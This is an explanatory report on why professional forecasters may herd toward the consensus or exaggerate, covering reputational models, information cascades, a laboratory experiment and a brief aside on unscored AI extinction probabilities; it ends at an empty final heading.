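# Herding and Contrarianism Among Professional Forecasters, and AI Extinction Probabilities That Are Never Scored

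## What does it mean for a forecaster to herd or to exaggerate?

Herding and exaggeration are two ways a professional forecaster's published number can differ from what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who herds gives too little weight to private information in order to agree with other people. A forecaster who exaggerates gives private information too much weight, which puts the published number further from other forecasts than an honest one would be. Economists have looked for both mainly among people who forecast economic growth, inflation, exchange rates and company earnings. These forecasters publish dated numbers year after year, and anyone can soon compare them with the outcomes.

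Forecasters can have reasons to herd or exaggerate even though their reputations depend on accuracy. In the model in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), a forecaster who only wants to look well informed will not report honestly to people who expect honesty, but will move the number toward what they already think. A forecaster competing for a prize for the closest guess will move it away. The usual presumption is that forecasters publish their best estimates, since that is the surest way to be accurate. The economists Michael Keane and David Runkle used this argument in 1990 to justify treating survey answers as a measure of what forecasters expect. They reasoned that professionals sell the same numbers to clients and so have a financial reason to get them right. Data on real forecasters often show errors of a kind that honest reporting would not produce,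 though researchers disagree about the cause.

### The honest forecast

Suppose forecasters are predicting next year's economic growth. Everyone can read the same official statistics and newspapers, and from these everyone expects growth of 2%. This shared expectation, before any forecaster speaks, is the *prior*. One forecaster also has information that the public lacks, perhaps from a better statistical model or from talking to manufacturers. From this information alone, the forecaster would estimate growth of 4%. That estimate is the forecaster's *private signal*, which equals true growth plus an error that the forecaster cannot see.

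The *honest forecast* is the forecaster's actual best estimate, which combines the prior with the private signal. As Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain, it typically falls between the two, because a sensible forecaster knows that the signal is noisy and that public information usually points in the right direction. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

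honest forecast = (νμ + τs) / (ν + τ)

Here μ is the mean of the prior (2%), s is the signal (4%), and ν and τ are their respective precisions. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a source with a narrower spread of errors gets more weight. If the two sources are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%. It rises to 3.5% if the signal is three times as precise as the prior, and falls to 2.5% if the reverse is true.

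Keane and Runkle's argument works well if someone pays the forecaster by a fixed rule, such as docking pay in proportion to the squared error. *Scoring* means comparing a forecast with the known outcome and rewarding accuracy by such a rule. Suppose the prior and the signal each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. After combining them, the forecaster expects growth of 3% with a variance of ½, so a published forecast of f has an expected squared error of ½ + (f − 3)².

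| Published forecast | Weight on the signal | Expected squared error | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1.5 | Shading, all the way to the prior |
| 2.5% | ¼ | 0.75 | Shading |
| 3% | ½ | 0.5 | Honest forecast |
| 3.5% | ¾ | 0.75 | Exaggeration |
| 4% | 1 | 1.5 | Exaggeration, all the way to the signal |

*Shading* means reporting a number closer to the prior or the consensus than one's honest forecast, and *exaggeration*, which some papers call anti-herding or contrarianism, means reporting a number further away. The forecaster in the last row who publishes 4% is exaggerating, even though that is what the private information showed, because the report ignores everything the public already knew.

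A forecast's distance from the crowd is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecaster is herding or exaggerating. If a forecaster has a signal of 6% and an honest forecast of 4% but publishes 3.5%, the published number looks bold even though the forecaster has shaded it toward the crowd. Another forecaster, with a signal of 2.4% and an honest forecast of 2.2%, exaggerates by publishing 2.4%, although that number looks timid.

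The *consensus* is the average of all published forecasts, and it need not equal the prior. Suppose growth will be 4%, and a hundred forecasters receive independent signals scattered around that figure. If they all report honestly, each forecast falls halfway between the forecaster's signal and the prior, and the consensus comes out near 3%, so forecasters as a group are about a point too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honest forecasters with noisy signals will produce this kind of shared miss, though journalists tend to read it as herding. For the same reason, honest forecasts vary less from year to year than the economy does.

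The labels can also be ambiguous when the prior differs from the consensus. Suppose the prior is 2%, the consensus is 3%, and a forecaster's honest estimate is 2.5%. Publishing 2.8% instead would be herding relative to the consensus but exaggeration relative to the prior. In models where everyone publishes at the same time, no one can see the consensus in advance, so the prior is the natural reference point. Empirical researchers cannot observe the prior directly, and some use the consensus instead.

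### The audience

Few forecasters work under a fixed scoring rule. Their prospects depend on the employers, clients, journalists and members of the public who judge them. This report calls these people the *audience*, though papers on the subject usually use "the market" or "the evaluator". A forecaster can publish 3.5% as easily as 3%, and the number helps or hurts the forecaster only through what the audience infers from it. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*, or *reputational cheap talk* when the speaker wants to be thought well informed.

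If an audience knows that the prior is 2% and that the prior and the signal are equally precise, and it takes a forecast of 3% as honest, it can work out that the signal was 4%. Once the growth figure is out, it can check how close that signal was, which gives the forecaster a motive to shade the forecast. In a *forecasting contest*, by contrast, the organisers announce the rule beforehand and award the prize to the most accurate entrant, so a forecaster has to consider how many rivals will be equally close.

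The audience can adapt too. If forecasters always publish 2.5% when they believe 3%, readers who know the habit will infer 3%. Economists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, in which forecasters do the best they can for themselves given how the audience interprets their forecasts, and the audience interprets them correctly. This distinguishes two harms. A reader may take a distorted number at face value, or even a reader who fully understands the incentives may be unable to recover the forecaster's private information.

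### Agreement and boldness without strategy

Forecasters can bunch together without any of them trying to. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious" herding, as opposed to "intentional" herding, in which people copy others. Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, after which many investors sell shares at once because they have all read the same news. Similarly, if new official figures lowered the growth forecasters' prior from 2% to 1%, every honest forecast would fall by half a point on the same day. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, reserves the word "herding" for forecasters who put too much weight on the views of others, which makes their forecasts less accurate.

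Forecasters may also follow others because they think the others know something. Suppose the forecaster with the 4% signal sees that an equally well-informed rival has published 2%. If the rival is honest, the rival's own signal must have been 2%. The best estimate is now the average of the prior and the two signals, (2 + 4 + 2) / 3, or about 2.7%. Moving from 3% to 2.7% brings the forecaster closer to the rival without shading, because the honest forecast has changed.

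Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review models in which this sort of deference leads people who choose later in a sequence to ignore their own information entirely, even though everyone is only trying to make the right choice and has no reputation to protect. Many economists also call this herding, but Bikhchandani and colleagues prefer "information cascade" because "herding" has several meanings even within their own field. The forecaster's motive matters for the remedy, because an anonymous survey might change the answer of someone who shades a forecast to protect a reputation but not of someone who defers sincerely.

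Boldness has innocent explanations too. Consider four forecasters who all receive the 4% signal and all publish 3.5%:

- One believes 3% and adds half a point to stand out. Only this forecaster is exaggerating.
- Another is overconfident. This forecaster thinks the signal is three times as precise as the prior, when in truth the two are equal, and sincerely arrives at 3.5%.
- Another reads the public evidence differently and starts from a personal prior of 3%. Averaging that with the signal gives 3.5%, again sincerely.
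- The last believes 3% but works for a firm that earns more when clients buy shares, and so talks growth up.

The fourth case is partisan bias, in which the forecaster cares more about getting the audience to act in a certain way than about their own reputation. Unlike exaggeration, it always pushes forecasts in the same direction. With a signal of 0%, the honest forecast would be 1%. An exaggerator would publish something lower, such as 0.5%, while the partisan would still add half a point and publish 1.5%. Over many forecasts, only the exaggerator's distortions cancel out, so researchers have a reasonable chance of telling the two apart.

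Overconfidence and differing priors are much harder to rule out. Marinovic and colleagues concede that their evidence of exaggeration among forecasters of American growth would also fit overconfidence, and that differing priors could have inflated their estimate. Clements adds that noise in forecasts can make standard statistical tests indicate herding where there is none. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, similarly attribute most of the disagreement among currency forecasts to differing beliefs, noise and individual error. Motives still matter in practice, because new rules for rewarding forecasters could change what an exaggerator publishes but would give overconfident forecasters who already report sincerely no obvious reason to change their forecasts.

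### Where the question came from

The suspicion that reputation rewards conformity is older than any of these models. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that someone who invests for the long term on behalf of a committee, a board or a bank has to act in ways that look rash to average opinion. If the investor succeeds, people only become surer that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they show him little mercy. Keynes therefore remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was writing about investors and gave no mechanism, but he already described an audience that judges people by how their choices look as well as by how they turn out.

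A few years earlier, the American economist Alfred Cowles had asked whether forecasters had any skill at all. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) examined 45 professional agencies that picked shares or predicted the market. Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reprints the results. Sixteen financial services made some 7,500 recommendations between January 1928 and July 1932, which did worse than the average share by 1.43% a year. Twenty-four publications that forecast the market as a whole did 4% a year worse than random guessing would have. The best records were little better than luck would explain.

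Cowles also judged William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, who made 90 calls on the market over 26 years and got 45 right and 45 wrong. Even though the outcomes were known, *The Dow Theory*, a later re-analysis of the same evidence, reached the opposite conclusion about Hamilton's ability. Cowles was measuring skill, and a poor record does not show whether a forecaster knew little or knew more than he published. Marinovic and colleagues ask whether checking their records is enough to keep forecasters truthful.

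*The Livingston Survey* (Croushore, 1997) suggests why forecasters might herd or exaggerate. The survey is a twice-yearly poll of economists that a newspaper columnist began in 1946 and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia later took over. The bank publishes a list of the participants but does not disclose who made which forecast. If it did, Croushore wrote, some participants might move their forecasts toward the consensus for fear of bad press if they were wrong, and others might publish startling numbers in the hope of "stand[ing] out from the crowd". He offered this conjecture as a reason for the survey's anonymity and had not measured either effect. If both habits exist in the same group, a researcher who looks only at the average forecaster could miss them both.

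### Forecasts that nobody can check

Some experts on artificial intelligence now state a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called *p(doom)*. These experts have audiences too, but no outcome will ever score their forecasts. Extinction would leave nobody to score them, and survival to any given date is compatible with both a 1% forecast and a 20% one. A growth forecaster's number, by contrast, can be compared with an official figure the next year. Marinovic and colleagues observe that if nobody ever observed the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always report the prior. That result assumes a shared prior, which is hard to find for an event without precedent, and it leaves out experts who want their number to change what governments and companies do.

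## Why would a forecaster who wants to look accurate lean toward the consensus?

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that forecasters have a reason to shade their forecasts when their audience trusts them to be honest and judges them by the private signal behind the published number rather than the number itself. In their model, all forecasters publish at the same moment, so they shade toward the prior.

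### How the audience judges talent

The model adds *talent* to the growth example. A talented forecaster's signals tend to fall closer to the true growth figure. Nobody knows how talented a particular forecaster is, including the forecaster, and everyone starts with the same beliefs about it. Events then happen in this order:

1. The forecaster receives a private signal.
2. The forecaster publishes a number.
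3. Everyone learns the growth figure.
4. The audience infers the signal from the published number, compares it with the growth figure, and revises its opinion of the forecaster's talent.

The forecaster cares only about that final opinion. They get no bonus for accuracy and don't care what readers do with the forecast.

The audience infers the signal instead of just measuring the forecast's error because a forecast partly reflects the prior, which anyone could have looked up. Someone with a worthless signal could publish respectable forecasts for years by repeating expectations already reported in the newspapers. To judge talent, the audience has to remove the prior from the forecast and recover the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that a smaller gap between signal and outcome is always stronger evidence of talent.

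### Why honesty does not pay

In the running example, the prior is 2% and an equally precise signal is 4%, so the honest forecast is 3%. An audience that expects honesty infers the 4% signal from that forecast.

The forecaster, however, expects growth of 3%, not 4%, and so expects the inferred signal to miss by a full point. The forecaster would expect to look more accurate if the audience believed the signal had been 3%. An honest forecaster with a 3% signal would publish 2.5%, so this forecaster has a reason to publish 2.5% too.

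| Published forecast | Signal the audience infers | Expected squared gap between inferred signal and growth | Expected squared error of the forecast itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 4% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5% | 5% | 4.5 | 0.75 |

A fixed scoring rule based on the forecast's own error would reward a forecast of 3%, but the trusting audience rewards 2.5% and rates the honest forecaster no higher than someone who merely repeats the prior. Squaring the gap is a convenience, since the best choice is the same for any reputational penalty that grows with the gap and treats misses in both directions alike.

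The general formula applies the weight on the signal twice:

shaded forecast = w²s + (1 − w²)μ, where w = τ / (τ + ν)

The forecaster first uses the weight w to turn the real signal into a best estimate. They then pretend that this estimate was the signal and publish the forecast that would be honest in that case, which applies w a second time. With w = ½, the signal ends up with a weight of ¼, so the published forecast is ¼ × 4% + ¾ × 2% = 2.5%.

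The signal's error also explains the motive. A signal well above the prior is probably high partly by luck. When this forecaster receives a signal of 4%, growth averages 3%, so the signal is one percentage point too high on average. In general, the expected error is ν(s − μ) / (τ + ν). The forecaster can predict this error before publishing. Pretending to have seen 3% removes it from the signal that the audience will later check, leaving only the unpredictable part of the error.

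Marinovic and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict over public information. The audience wants to filter that information out of the forecast, while the forecaster wants to use it to make their private information look more accurate. If the forecaster succeeds, they get credit for private knowledge when they were really drawing on public information.

Shading is largest when the prior and the signal are equally precise, at half a percentage point in this example. If the signal is three times as precise as the prior, the honest forecast is 3.5% and the shaded one is about 3.1%. If it is nine times as precise, the forecasts are 3.8% and about 3.6%.

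The same forecaster would honestly report 3% to two other kinds of audience. One commits in advance to judging forecasts by their raw error. The other mistakes the published number for the signal itself, and so never tries to remove the prior's influence. The forecaster has an incentive to shade the number when the audience works back from it to the signal but assumes the forecast is honest.

### Why the shading defeats itself

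A rational audience will learn this habit and read 2.5% as a signal of 4%, so the forecaster will again appear to have a signal that is probably a point too high. To pass for someone with a 3% signal, the forecaster must now publish 2.25%. Once readers learn that habit too, the forecaster must publish 2.125%, and so on toward the prior.

As long as each signal leads to its own forecast, the audience can work out the signal from the forecast, so a forecaster who saw 4% would rather publish the forecast that a 3% signal leads to. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that no equilibrium fully reveals the forecaster's information.

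In one equilibrium, which economists call "babbling", the forecaster publishes the same number whatever the signal, so the audience learns nothing from it and rightly ignores it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found an equilibrium in which the audience learns something. The forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the prior, and publishes the best estimate of growth that a reader could form from that fact alone:

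μ ± √(2τ / (πν(ν + τ)))

In the example, forecasters publish about 2.56% if their signal is above the prior and 1.44% if it is below. Two forecasters whose honest forecasts are 3% and 2.1% therefore both publish 2.56%.

Reporting "above" helps a forecaster's reputation more than reporting "below" if growth exceeds 2%, and less if growth is lower. The chance that growth will exceed 2% is 92% after a 4% signal and 61% after a 2.4% signal, so a forecaster with either signal would not gain by switching from "above" to "below". A forecaster whose signal is exactly 2% is indifferent between the two.

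These forecasts are coarse, but they are not biased toward the prior. The forecaster who believes 3% publishes a number that is too low, and the one who believes 2.1% publishes one that is too high. But when forecasters publish 2.56%, growth averages 2.56%. A reader who takes the number at face value will not be systematically wrong, but cannot tell exactly what each forecaster believed.

The size of that loss follows from the same assumptions. Averaging over all the signals a forecaster might receive gives these squared errors:

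| What the forecaster does | Forecast after a 4% signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3% | 0.50 |
| Shades, with an audience that expects honesty | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| Reveals only "above" or "below" | 2.56% | 0.68 |
| Always publishes the prior | 2% | 1.00 |

After a 4% signal, the shaded forecast (2.5%) and the "above" forecast (2.56%) are almost the same, but the shaded one carries more information. Anyone who knew the shading habit could work out the exact signal from 2.5%, whereas 2.56% could have come from any signal above 2%. An audience that anticipates its forecasters' strategy can therefore learn less about growth than one that takes their forecasts at face value.

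The forecasters do not benefit either. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) point out in *Reputational cheap talk* that a rational audience's opinions of a forecaster's talent must average out to its initial opinion. If a forecaster's pay rises in proportion to perceived talent, average pay is the same in every equilibrium, however much information reaches the audience.

Shading could still appear because some audiences never realize that forecasters shade. It can also survive among rational people if a forecaster's payoff depends on something besides reputation. Marinovic and colleagues add a contest for accuracy to the reputational motive, so the published number affects the forecaster's payoff directly and is no longer cheap talk. If reputation matters more than the contest but does not dominate it, forecasters shade toward the prior in equilibrium, and a knowledgeable reader can still recover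 every signal. If reputation dominates, that equilibrium disappears and forecasts become coarse again. Evidence of shading in real forecasts would therefore fit mixed motives or a gullible audience better than the pure reputational model.

### Direction without strength

In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) used a model in which outcomes and signals both lie between −1 and 1, and talent is the chance that a signal comes from an informative source instead of being pure noise. They proved that no equilibrium in this model has more than two messages, so the expert can credibly convey the direction of the private information ("above" or "below") but not its strength ("slightly above" or "far above").

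The reason is easiest to see when the prior is balanced around zero. Suppose that experts did use both "slightly above" and "far above". An expert with some borderline signal would then be indifferent between them. But that expert wants to seem to have received a more moderate signal, for the same reason that the growth forecaster wanted to turn 4% into 3%. "Slightly above" suggests a signal weaker than the borderline and "far above" suggests a stronger one, so the expert strictly prefers "slightly above". Experts with signals just above the borderline prefer it too. This is true wherever the border is drawn, so experts keep switching to "slightly above" until none of them says "far above".

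This problem does not arise at the border between "above" and "below", because an expert whose signal matches the prior cannot claim a more moderate one and finds the two messages equally attractive.

Ottaviani and Sørensen open the paper with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than their size. Their model is one explanation, but honest forecasters with noisy signals would also find direction easier to predict than size.

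The limit of two messages depends on the kind of signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen built a counterexample in which uninformative signals tend to be extreme. A moderate message then becomes more attractive because it suggests the expert was not just picking up noise, and an equilibrium with three messages exists. Some loss of information is much more general. In *Reputational cheap talk*, they proved that when signals vary continuously and carry information about talent, full honesty fails for almost any combination of prior and reputational payoff.

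A lopsided prior can prevent an expert from conveying any information. *Professional advice* includes a version with only two possible outcomes, where the expert in effect gives a probability for a yes-or-no event. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the prior probability is below one third or above two thirds, no expert can say anything credible, however good their reputation. If the expert's signal has an even chance of coming from the informative source, the prior has to lie between about 49.3% and 50.7%. Outside that range, an expert whose signal falls on the border between the two messages prefers the one that favours the likelier outcome, wherever the border is drawn. No border is therefore stable, and the audience learns nothing.

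The growth model has no such cut-off, and "above" or "below" remains credible however precise the prior is. A signal in that model can in principle be extreme enough to outweigh any prior, whereas the strength of signals in *Professional advice* is bounded. Whether an expert can credibly challenge a near-certain public belief therefore depends on how strong private evidence can be.

### When honesty survives, and what the result assumes

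Forecasters have an incentive to shade their forecasts only when both public and private information matter. Without an informative prior, a forecaster with a signal of 4% honestly forecasts 4%. That forecast has no predictable error to remove, and honesty is an equilibrium. *Reputational cheap talk* illustrates this with outcomes spread evenly around a circle, like the wind's direction in a place where it blows equally often from every side. A perfect signal also removes the incentive, because it makes the prior irrelevant. Honesty is also an equilibrium when a signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because no number other than the signal has any real chance of being exactly right.

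Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters still have an incentive to shade their forecasts if the audience sees the outcome only imperfectly, as happens when statistical offices revise their growth figures. The incentive also remains if the audience judges a forecaster on several variables or on a whole record of past forecasts. The audience can learn more about talent from a long record, but the forecaster still chose each number in it with the audience's judgement in mind.

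The assumption that forecasters do not know their own talent matters much more. Ottaviani and Sørensen call it questionable over a long career. A forecaster remembers every signal, while the audience sees only the distorted forecasts, so the forecaster should learn faster how good those signals are. Forecasters who know their own talent have a motive to exaggerate, because better forecasters depart from the prior more often.

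The model also treats reputation as the payoff and assumes that the audience always learns the outcome. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert recommends either a safe action or a risky one, and the audience sees a revealing outcome only if someone takes the risky one. Experts with higher reputations demand stronger evidence before recommending the risky action, provided that, as reputation rises, a visible failure hurts increasingly more than a success helps. The result applies only loosely to growth forecasters, because their forecasts are compared with the outcome even when they publish a cautious number.

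### A laboratory test

To test the reputational model directly, a researcher must know the forecaster's private signal as well as the published forecast, but real forecasters rarely reveal their private signals. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) therefore created the signals in a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan.

The private signal was the colour of a ball's shell, and the outcome was the colour of its hidden core. Each was either blue or orange. A computer drew each ball from one of two urns, with equal probability. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half orange, regardless of the colour of the cores. The urn represented talent, and neither participant knew which urn was in use.

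One participant, the forecaster, chose before seeing the shell either to report its colour truthfully or to report blue no matter what. The forecaster could not report orange after seeing blue. A second participant, the evaluator, played the audience, who saw the report and the core and then stated a probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The forecaster's pay was proportional to that probability, and a scoring rule rewarded the evaluator for accuracy.

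Meloso and colleagues varied the prior by putting either six or eight blue cores among the ten balls in each urn. Counting the balls shows why this should matter:

- With six blue cores per urn, the two urns together hold nine balls with orange shells, and six of these have orange cores. A forecaster who sees an orange shell should expect an orange core with probability 2/3.
- With eight blue cores per urn, only seven balls have orange shells, and three of these have orange cores. The forecaster should now expect a *blue* core, with probability 4/7.

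An evaluator who trusts the forecaster should assign a probability of 2/3 to the informative urn after a correct report and zero after a wrong one, so the forecaster does best by reporting the more likely core color. A forecaster who sees an orange shell therefore reports orange honestly if there are six blue cores, but hides the shell's color by reporting blue if there are eight. With six, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but so can always reporting blue, because an evaluator who expects lies gives little credit for accuracy. With eight, always reporting blue is the only equilibrium.

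The honest equilibrium exists because there are only two possible signals, so a forecaster cannot shade a report slightly and must either tell the truth or lie outright. The experiment can therefore show whether people hide unlikely signals to protect their reputations, but not how far they would shade a number or whether their forecasts would become coarse.

The main sessions had 94 participants, each of whom played 64 rounds. In separate sessions, Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with computers to vary what the evaluator believed. Some computers were programmed to treat every report as truthful, while others started with an uncertain estimate of the forecasters' honesty and updated it from experience. The table shows how often experienced forecasters chose to be truthful.

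| Evaluator | Six blue cores in ten | Eight blue cores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 37% |
| Computer that trusts every report | about 66% | about 34% |
| Computer that learns from experience | about 47% | about 37% |

Both manipulations worked in the direction the theory implies. Forecasters facing human evaluators were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. A trusting evaluator raised truth-telling by 17 percentage points with six blue cores, where trust makes honesty advantageous to the forecaster, but made no significant difference with eight, where it does not. The learning computers produced almost the same behaviour as humans.

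Individual behavior matched the equilibrium much less closely. Only 15% of the forecasters facing humans were mostly truthful with six blue cores and mostly untruthful with eight. Another 41% misreported most of the time in both conditions, which is also consistent with equilibrium, and 30% mostly told the truth in both. The rest fit none of these patterns.

In an earlier draft, Meloso and colleagues singled out two results that standard theory had not predicted. One was how often forecasters told the truth when doing so lowered their expected score. With eight blue cores and human evaluators, they could expect about 10 points more, on a scale of 100, from always reporting blue, yet they chose to be truthful 37% of the time. A dislike of lying would explain the group who told the truth in both conditions. In the published version, the researchers put more emphasis on how often people misreported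 with six blue cores, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. But given how the evaluators actually judged them, forecasters in that condition could expect only about 2 points more from telling the truth.

Surprisingly, evaluators also overreacted to accuracy. Forecasters lied more with eight blue cores, so evaluators should have learned less about the urn from a wrong blue report. Given how forecasters behaved, a correct evaluator would have put the chance of the informative urn at 44% after such a report, but the real evaluators put it at 30% on average. Their judgements implied that they thought forecasters were more honest with eight blue cores than with six, when forecasters were in fact less honest.

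Meloso and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a learning model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. When eight cores in ten are blue, someone who always says "blue" is right 80% of the time and can easily pass for honest. When that report turns out wrong, the evaluator blames bad information, although the forecaster may have seen an orange shell and said "blue" anyway.

This mistake made lying less attractive. With eight blue cores, always reporting blue was worth 10 points more than telling the truth, but it would have been worth about 22 points more if evaluators had judged correctly. Meloso and colleagues suggest that clients might get better forecasts if experts' past accuracy were more prominent, partly because this could encourage the same mistake. They also advise firms to trust experts more when the outcome is very uncertain, and to discount their advice when the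 firm already has a good idea of the answer.

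## When do forecasters copy those who spoke first?

Most forecasters publish at different times, so someone who issues a growth forecast in March can first read rivals' February forecasts. The March forecaster might follow them because the rivals may have useful information, or because disagreeing could damage the forecaster's reputation. Economists modelled these two motives separately in the early 1990s, but the models turned out to be more alike than they first seemed.

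### Smart and dumb managers

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied company managers who decide one after another whether to invest. A decision to invest amounts to a public forecast that a project will succeed, so their analysis also applies to forecasters who answer a yes-or-no question in turn.

Each manager is either "smart", with an informative private signal, or "dumb", with a signal that is pure noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. Smart managers' signals are correlated because they all observe parts of the same truth, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others, while dumb managers' errors are unrelated. Managers care only about how likely the audience thinks they are to be smart after seeing everyone's decisions and the result.

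Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011) gives formulas for a simple version with two managers. Suppose half of all managers are smart and the project has an even chance of success. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb manager's 50%, so a signal from a manager of unknown ability is right 65% of the time. Two smart managers always receive the same signal.

The first manager has nobody to copy and does best by following the signal. The second manager sees that decision before choosing. If the audience expects the second manager to follow the signal too, it will end up with these estimates of the chance that the second manager is smart:

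| Second manager's decision | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

The bottom row is lower because two smart managers never disagree. Imagine 400 pairs of managers, 100 for each combination of smart and dumb, all facing projects that turn out well:

- The second manager is wrong alone in 75 pairs. In 10 of these the second manager is smart and the first is dumb, in 40 it is the other way round, and in 25 both are dumb. The second manager is therefore smart in 10 cases out of 75, or 13%.
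- Both managers are wrong in 65 pairs. Both are smart in 20 of these, only the second is smart in 10, only the first in 10, and neither in 25. The second manager is smart in 30 cases out of 65, or 46%.

Suppose the first manager has invested and the second receives a bad signal. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and leave the project with an even chance of success. The audience's estimate will average 33% if the second manager follows the bad signal and declines, but about 56% if the second manager invests, so the second manager ignores the bad signal and copies the first.

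A second manager with a good signal would have invested anyway, so the decision to invest no longer reveals anything. An audience that understands this will leave its estimate at 50%. Copying therefore does not raise the estimate, but it is still better than disagreeing, which lowers the estimate to 33% if the audience takes disagreement as a sign of a contrary signal.

### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein's explanation is often called "sharing the blame". A manager who is wrong alone looks dumb, but when two managers make the same mistake, the audience can assume that the same evidence misled two smart people.

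The example also shows how strong this motive can be. A second manager who only wanted to be right would contradict the first whenever the first was more likely wrong than right. With the audience in the table, the second manager would have to be about 88% sure the first was wrong before contradicting the first.

The model gives a mechanism for Keynes's remark about failing conventionally. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) names that remark as a motivation for the model and cites evidence that companies tend to dismiss top managers when the company does worse than its industry, but not when the whole industry fails. That fits blame-sharing, although a board would also be right to treat an industry-wide slump as weak evidence about its own manager.

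### Copying because others know something

People may also copy when they have no reputation at stake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Public information gives restaurant A a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has an equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour restaurant B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal is cancelled out by the first person's choice, so the second person follows the public information and chooses A, as does everyone after them.

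That person goes to A. The second person's signal favours B, but it only cancels out the first person's, so the second person follows the prior and goes to A too. A second person whose signal favoured A would have done the same, so the third person learns nothing from this choice and faces the same problem. All one hundred end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed the private signal, the third and everyone after that would have gone to B.

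Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached a similar result independently. In their simplest model, people choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right at the start, and toss a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced. Once the first two people make the same choice, everyone after them ignores any contrary signal. If each signal is right 65% of the time, such a cascade begins after two people 77% of the time. Cascades settle on the wrong option 31% of the time, however many people join, compared with 35% for a person acting alone. Pooling a hundred signals, by contrast, would almost always identify the right option.

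Cascades are also fragile. People in the queue know that the crowd's choice rests on very few signals, so even a public announcement slightly less informative than one private signal can make them use their own information again.

Growth forecasters are less exposed to this problem because they publish numbers. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that when people can choose from a continuous range, even a small change in belief usually changes their choice. Later forecasters can therefore infer the signal behind each earlier forecast and combine it with their own.

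Rounding can bring the problem back. After nine honest forecasts, the prior and the nine signals together are ten times as precise as the tenth forecaster's signal. If the public estimate is then 3% and the tenth signal is 4%, the honest forecast is about 3.09%, which rounds to 3% if forecasts are given to the nearest half point. Concern for reputation can have the same effect because it can also make forecasts coarse.

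### Does reputational herding need correlated signals?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying depended on smart managers' signals being correlated. If the signals were independent, the audience would judge the second manager only by the result. In the example, it would put the chance that the manager is smart at 62% after a correct decision and 29% after a wrong one. When the two managers' signals conflict, either decision is equally likely to succeed or fail. The audience's estimate would therefore average 45% whichever decision the second manager made, so the manager would have no reason to copy.

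In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this tie is a coincidence. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that smart and dumb managers are equally likely to receive a good signal, so a manager learns nothing about their own ability from receiving one. In the example, this assumption holds only if the prior chance of success is exactly 50%.

Suppose instead that the initial chance of success is 60% and all signals are independent. The first manager receives a good signal and invests. The second receives a bad signal, which cancels out the good one and leaves the chance of success at 60%. Investing gives the second manager an average estimate of 48%, and declining gives 42%, so the second manager copies the first even though there is no blame to share.

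This copying can be costly. Suppose success earns $1 million and failure loses $2 million. The first manager's good signal raises the chance of success to 74%, which makes investing worthwhile. The second manager's bad signal lowers it back to 60%, and at that chance investing loses $200,000 on average. An owner with the same information would decline, but the second manager copies the first and invests.

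Starting from even odds does not prevent copying for long. The first manager's decision moves the odds, so Scharfstein and Stein's assumption of even odds can no longer hold for the second manager. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that reputational herding must begin in a long enough sequence of managers with independent signals, whatever the starting odds. They also built an example with some blank signals, in which the second manager can herd despite even starting odds and independent signals.

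The comment therefore strengthens Scharfstein and Stein's conclusion but changes the explanation. Managers copy because they want to choose the option most likely to prove right, and earlier decisions have changed which option that is. A single forecaster shades toward the prior for the same reason, but here earlier speakers have moved the prior. Sharing the blame gives managers more reason to copy, but they can copy even when they have no blame to share.

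Correlation still matters when each manager has a private hint about their own ability. With even odds again, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that if signals are independent, even managers with encouraging hints will copy unless the hint raises their chance of being smart above about 55%. If smart managers' signals are perfectly correlated, the threshold is about 67%. Between the two thresholds, the second manager copies only because blame is shared.

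### Telling the two causes apart

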